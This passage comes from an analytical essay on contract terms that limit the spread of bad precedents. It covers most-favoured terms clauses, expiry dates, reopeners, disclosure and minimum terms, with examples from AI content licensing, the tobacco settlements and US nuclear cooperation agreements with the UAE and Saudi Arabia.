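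| Many publishers with similar content face one lab | A group, where the law allows it; otherwise, whoever can get fair terms early | The lab can stop buying once it has enough |
| A publisher owns an archive that nobody can replace | Other publishers | The archive keeps its value while others test the market |
| A powerful buyer wants the same loose terms from every lab | No lab alone; a law or a public draft should come first | The first refusal invites punishment, and the first acceptance weakens the other labs |
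| Nobody knows whether a new term will work | A small party in a short trial, then a prominent one | Mistakes stay cheap, but the market ignores obscure examples |
| Labs want to cap how capable their models become | The leading labs at the same time, through separate public pledges or a law | A lab that stops alone falls behind, and a private pact risks breaking antitrust law |

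## Terms that limit the harm of a bad precedent

Even a well-chosen first signer can accept terms it later regrets, and later signers may then get the same terms. Negotiators can reduce that risk when they draft the first contract, mostly with clauses that long predate AI labs. Each clause has side effects. For example, the best-known clause protects the first signer but can hold down the price for everyone else.

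### Most-favoured terms clauses

A most-favoured terms clause promises a signer any better terms given to later signers. It appeals most to the first signers, who know least about what their signature is worth.

Suppose a publisher licenses its articles to a lab for five years at $10 million a year and gets such a clause. Two years later the lab agrees to pay a rival publisher $15 million a year. The clause raises the first publisher's fee to the same amount, which adds $5 million a year for the remaining three years.

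Under the clause, paying the rival $15 million a year would cost the lab $20 million, because the lab must also pay the first publisher an extra dollar for every dollar the rival gets above $10 million. If the rival's articles are worth $18 million a year to the lab, it would pay up to $18 million without the clause but only $14 million with it. If the rival won't accept less than $15 million, there is no deal, and the first publisher gets no raise.

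The effect grows with the number of publishers that hold the clause:

| Earlier licences at $10 million with the clause | Yearly cost of paying the rival $15 million | Most the lab would pay the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | $18 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $14 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $12 million |
| 10 | $65 million | $10.7 million |

A most-favored-nation clause requires a lab that pays a later publisher more to raise its payments to earlier signers as well. A lab with ten such contracts can truthfully tell the eleventh publisher that it can't afford to pay much more than $10 million. The clause protects early signers if they sold too cheaply, but it also makes a better price less likely for everyone.

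In 1990 the US Congress entitled Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to drug prices about as good as the best private buyers got. Drug companies then behaved much like the lab, and their largest private discounts shrank by about half over the next three years.

### The tobacco settlements

In the mid-1990s American states began suing cigarette companies for the cost of treating smokers. One company, Liggett, broke with the others and settled in March 1996, according to The Texas Lawbook. In June 1997 the big manufacturers agreed to a national settlement worth $368.5 billion, but Congress never passed the law it required. Meanwhile the companies settled separately with the states closest to trial.

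These deals looked cheap. TIME's *State Settlements Create Smoke Screen* compared Florida's $11.3 billion with the $18 billion the state would have received under the national plan. But Mississippi, Florida and Texas each had a most-favoured terms clause. According to the Texas court papers on Law Insider, the clause there was triggered if the companies later reached a pre-verdict settlement on better terms with any government except the federal one.

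Minnesota took its case against the tobacco companies to trial and settled in May 1998, just before the jury began to deliberate. Its terms were better than those of the three states that had settled earlier, and the companies raised their payments to those states.

| State | Settled | First total, over 25 years | Total after Minnesota's deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | July 1997 | $3.4 billion | About $4 billion |
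| Florida | August 1997 | $11.3 billion | About $13 billion |
| Texas | January 1998 | $15.3 billion | Over $17 billion |
| Minnesota | May 1998 | $6.1 billion | |

Minnesota's $6.1 billion settlement therefore cost the companies more than $10 billion. In the publisher example, a cost like that prevents the deal. The cigarette companies paid because they otherwise faced a verdict from a jury that had spent months looking at their internal documents. The clause probably made them fight Minnesota harder, but the state still got a settlement because it was prepared to go to a verdict. Most publishers can't threaten a lab with anything comparable.

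The wording of the trigger also mattered. If the jury had reached a verdict before Minnesota settled, Texas would have had no claim under its clause, even if it had awarded Minnesota three times the settlement amount.

In November 1998 the other 46 states signed a joint settlement with the four largest tobacco manufacturers. The American Cancer Society values it at $246 billion over 25 years, a total that usually includes the four earlier state settlements.

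### AP's clause

Only one most-favoured terms clause in an AI content licence seems to be publicly known, and the source for it is anonymous. PYMNTS's *AP's Licensing Deal With OpenAI Includes First-Mover Safeguard* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that AP could change the terms of its July 2023 licence if another publisher got a better deal. The report linked the clause to uncertainty about what training data was worth.

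There is no public sign that AP's fee rose after News Corp signed its large deal with OpenAI. The clause may have been narrow, or OpenAI may have argued that the two deals weren't comparable, since News Corp's also covered display in ChatGPT. The clause evidently didn't make the News Corp deal too expensive for OpenAI, which suggests it was much weaker than the one in the worked example.

Licences are hard to compare even in good faith, because many combine fixed and usage-based fees. A lab could pay the rival $9 million fixed and $6 million for expected use, then argue that the rival's fixed fee is lower than the first publisher's $10 million. The rival might also supply 300,000 articles to the first publisher's 200,000, so that both earn $50 an article and the first publisher arguably has no grounds for complaint. Media Operator's *OpenAI’s deal streak with publishers continues* found in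 2024 that OpenAI's terms looked fairly standard from one publisher to the next, which would have made its licences easier to compare. But Digiday reported that the deals were shifting towards content for search by the time the Washington Post signed.

A careful clause would define which deals count, how to value credits and usage fees, and whether the holder must accept all the terms of the other party's deal or can choose only the best ones.

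### A gold standard that few countries adopted

The United States has used most-favoured terms clauses to spread a safety rule. Enrichment, the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel, can also produce material for a bomb. American companies can't export reactors or fuel to a country until the two governments have signed a cooperation agreement.

In April 2008 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which was planning its first reactors, announced that it would buy its fuel abroad and would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium. The UAE and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009, reopened it when President Obama took office, and brought a revised version into force that December. The agreement made the UAE's policy binding. *Senate Hearing 111-331* records testimony that the ban was "not merely a pledge". If the UAE breaks it, the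 United States can end cooperation and demand the return of American materials. The UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access, before it could receive any exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* reproduces two clauses that tie the U.S. agreement with the UAE to its agreements with other countries. Egypt's 1981 agreement entitles it to terms as favourable as those given to any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons, and to safeguards no more restrictive than theirs. The United States therefore had to make the UAE's terms at least as strict as Egypt's. The UAE got a similar clause, which was supposed to make its own stricter terms the minimum for the region.

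In 2010 a State Department spokesperson called the US nuclear agreement with the UAE, which bars the UAE from enriching uranium, "the gold standard". Jordan's talks with the United States stalled while its officials debated whether to keep the option of enriching. In December 2013 the Obama administration decided not to require the ban everywhere, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). Vietnam's 2014 agreement only states in its preamble that Vietnam intends to buy fuel on the international market. Of the 26 American agreements now in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

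The enrichment ban probably spread so little because the UAE had already decided not to enrich when it accepted the ban. Countries that hoped to enrich one day would have given up more, and Russia and China were also selling reactors. J Street's *What to Know About the US Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) adds Saudi Arabia's objection that the standard treats members of the Nonproliferation Treaty unequally, since the treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes.

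The United States and Saudi Arabia signed their own agreement in July 2026. It doesn't ban uranium enrichment or require the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5% after a two-year joint study if the governments then agree in writing, and a second study could raise the limit to 20%. The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, calls the deal a dangerous precedent. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, views it more favourably.

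The UAE's clause now works in the opposite direction, because the UAE can ask for details of the improved terms and for talks on amending its own agreement, which could mean dropping the ban. So a most-favoured terms clause protects a strict standard only as long as the party that signs all the agreements insists on that standard in each one. Once that party makes an exception, every holder of the clause can ask for the same.

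Even so, the clause commits the United States only to discuss with the UAE "the possibility of amending" the agreement. The United States also has to disclose the Saudi terms only as far as its agreements with Saudi Arabia allow, and two side letters on how the deal will work are confidential.

The clause also applies only to American nuclear cooperation agreements, so the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran couldn't trigger it. After that deal, Ed Royce, a Republican congressman, said the UAE's ambassador had told him that America's friends would now want the right to enrich uranium too, according to The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker*.

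### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider their terms if the contract ends on that date. Nine of the 26 nuclear agreements that Kerr and Nikitin list renew automatically. The one with Euratom, the European nuclear community, reached its 30-year limit in April 2026 and is still in force. Eleven have no renewal terms, so the governments would have to negotiate a new agreement and send it to Congress. One of these, the UAE's agreement, runs until December 2039.

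Short licences suit a market where prices are changing. AP had a two-year licence and could have renegotiated in 2025. Everything-PR lists Le Monde's March 2024 licence as lasting five years, so Le Monde may have to wait until 2029 unless its contract allows it to renegotiate earlier.

But expiry also lets the stronger side leave, as Meta did when it declined to renew its deals with Australian publishers. The school standard has a two-year limit too, so if Microsoft doesn't renew in 2028, the ban on selling student data could lapse along with any clause that turned out badly. One solution is to give terms different lifetimes. The UAE's ban on enrichment continues after the agreement ends for as long as the country holds nuclear items supplied under it. A publisher could similarly renegotiate its price every two years but make the lab's duty to delete its copies permanent.

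### Reopener clauses

A reopener lets the parties renegotiate a contract before it ends if a particular event happens. The actors' union has said it could use one to reopen talks on AI training after a favourable legal ruling. Labs' safety frameworks do something similar when they tie a lab's safeguards to what its rivals do.

A reopener needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. "A court rules that training requires a licence" is fairly clear, although the parties should specify which court and whether an appeal suspends the trigger. "A material change in the market" is vague enough to cause a lawsuit. Reopeners also need a default in case talks fail. If the old terms simply continue, as they would for the UAE, the side that likes them has little reason to negotiate seriously.

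Some contracts use a formula to adjust payments without negotiation, but the formula can itself cause a dispute decades later. Minnesota Medical Association's *Ellison Continues Pursuing Owed Tobacco Settlement Money* (2024) reports that Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds used a 2018 change in the federal corporate tax rate to pay Minnesota less under its 1998 settlement. The formula's drafters seem not to have foreseen this dispute. The state claimed that the companies owed more than $58 million plus interest, and a court agreed with its reading of the settlement.

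### Statements that a deal sets no precedent

The parties can also write that their agreement sets no precedent and promise not to cite it in other negotiations. These terms are easy to add and can make a lab more willing to grant an unusual concession, but they bind only the parties. If Anthropic and the authors had included them in their $1.5 billion settlement, other authors' lawyers could still have cited the payment of $3,000 a book. American rules of evidence limit the use of settlements to prove the value of a disputed claim at trial, but they don't limit what lawyers say in negotiations.

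Courts, too, can limit a ruling to one case and still see it cited in others. In Bush v. Gore, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances". Lawyers and lower courts have cited the case in election disputes since.

A no-precedent disclaimer has more force when it comes from the party that signs all the deals, because that party can act on it. The Obama administration decided in 2013 to consider each country individually, which in effect announced that the UAE's terms were not a precedent, and the next country to sign, Vietnam, got looser terms. Such a disclaimer can therefore keep good terms from spreading as easily as bad ones.

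### Publishing the terms

Publishing agreements lets later signers spot a bad term before they accept it. Britain publishes its memoranda with AI labs, and GSA's public drafts gave contractors the chance to get its any-lawful-purpose licence removed. Disclosure also makes most-favoured-terms clauses enforceable, since a publisher with such a clause can't claim a better price it doesn't know about.

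Publishing a bad price, however, gives every lab an opening bid, even though the first seller may have accepted it for reasons outsiders can't see, such as an urgent need for cash. Labs could also use published prices to avoid outbidding one another. Secrecy can also help a party make a one-time concession without offering it to everyone.

The table of contents of the 1998 tobacco settlement lists a section on an independent auditor who makes all the payment calculations (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). As a compromise, an auditor for content licences could read a lab's confidential contracts, compare them by an agreed method and tell a publisher only whether its fee should rise. The lab would need other publishers' permission to show the auditor their contracts, so this works best if every licence allows it from the start.

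### Minimum terms

A first agreement does less harm if everybody understands it as a minimum that followers may exceed. The Atomic Energy Act sets nine minimum conditions for nuclear cooperation, and the UAE accepted more, but most other countries did not go as far. A minimum can easily become the normal terms, because a follower that offers more is rewarded only if somebody is asking for more.

It also matters how hard it is to go below the minimum. An agreement that meets the nine conditions takes effect unless Congress blocks it, but if the president exempts a country from any of them, Congress must vote to approve the agreement. The rule on the Additional Protocol, which Congress passed in the 2020 defence budget law, is much weaker because a president can get round it by sending Congress a report and waiting 90 days. The Trump administration sent its report on Saudi Arabia in November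 2025.

Minimum terms also work better when people can rank the alternatives. Almost anybody can tell that a 48-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one, but inspection agreements can be harder to compare. Saudi Arabia offered a different inspection agreement instead of the Additional Protocol, and the administration called it an adequate substitute. The Arms Control Association replied that the substitute appears to cover only sites where the two countries work together, so inspectors might not get access to undeclared sites.

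### Trial periods

A trial lets the parties test a term before anyone treats it as settled. It needs a date, a measure of success and a rule for what happens if it fails. The Saudi enrichment study has a date, two years after the agreement takes effect, but its critics doubt that it has the other two. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study doesn't support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years. If so, either result could lead to enrichment. The Arms Control Association also warns that sensitive knowledge could leak during the study.

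A trial can also weaken a party that needs its terms to continue. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was only for a prototype, so the company had no right to keep its restrictions when the department wanted a wider rollout. A lab in that position would do better with a clause that carries the trial's restrictions over to any larger contract unless both sides agree to change them.

### What legislatures and regulators can do afterwards

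Signatories can claim better terms, let the contract expire or call for new talks, but these steps change only their own contract. Unlike a legislature, they can't bind a competitor that never signed.

The 1998 tobacco settlement used both powers. Cigarette makers that signed had to pay the states and might have lost customers to makers that didn't sign. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislative Assembly that the big fight in the negotiation was over how to encourage full participation. The settlement came with a model law that required non-signers to set money aside for each cigarette they sold. Products Liability Law Reporter explains that a state could lose part of its payment if it didn't pass the law or enforce it diligently. Arguments over enforcement lasted for years. Iowa sued over the money that companies withheld, and will get more than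 $171 million under a later settlement.

AI labs that signed the teachers' union's standard could ask for a similar state law, but they would have to avoid wording it so that only they could comply.

Regulators can also remove a clause that spreads bad terms. Apple's 2010 contracts with five large publishers included a most-favoured terms clause on e-book prices, which gave the publishers a strong reason to force higher prices on Amazon too. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that Apple had conspired with the publishers to raise prices and temporarily barred it from using such clauses in e-book contracts.

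Legislatures are less useful for fixing an individual deal. They could require labs to negotiate with publishers or disclose what they pay, but they are unlikely to change Le Monde's fee. They also often act late. Congress approved the first nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but blocked exports until the president certified that China met certain conditions. Congress suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the agreement did not begin to operate until March 1998.

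Congress could set conditions on exports to Saudi Arabia in the same way. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will take effect later in December, before the new Democratic majorities take their seats in January. Those majorities could then pass a law that allows exports only if Saudi Arabia accepts the Additional Protocol, but they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
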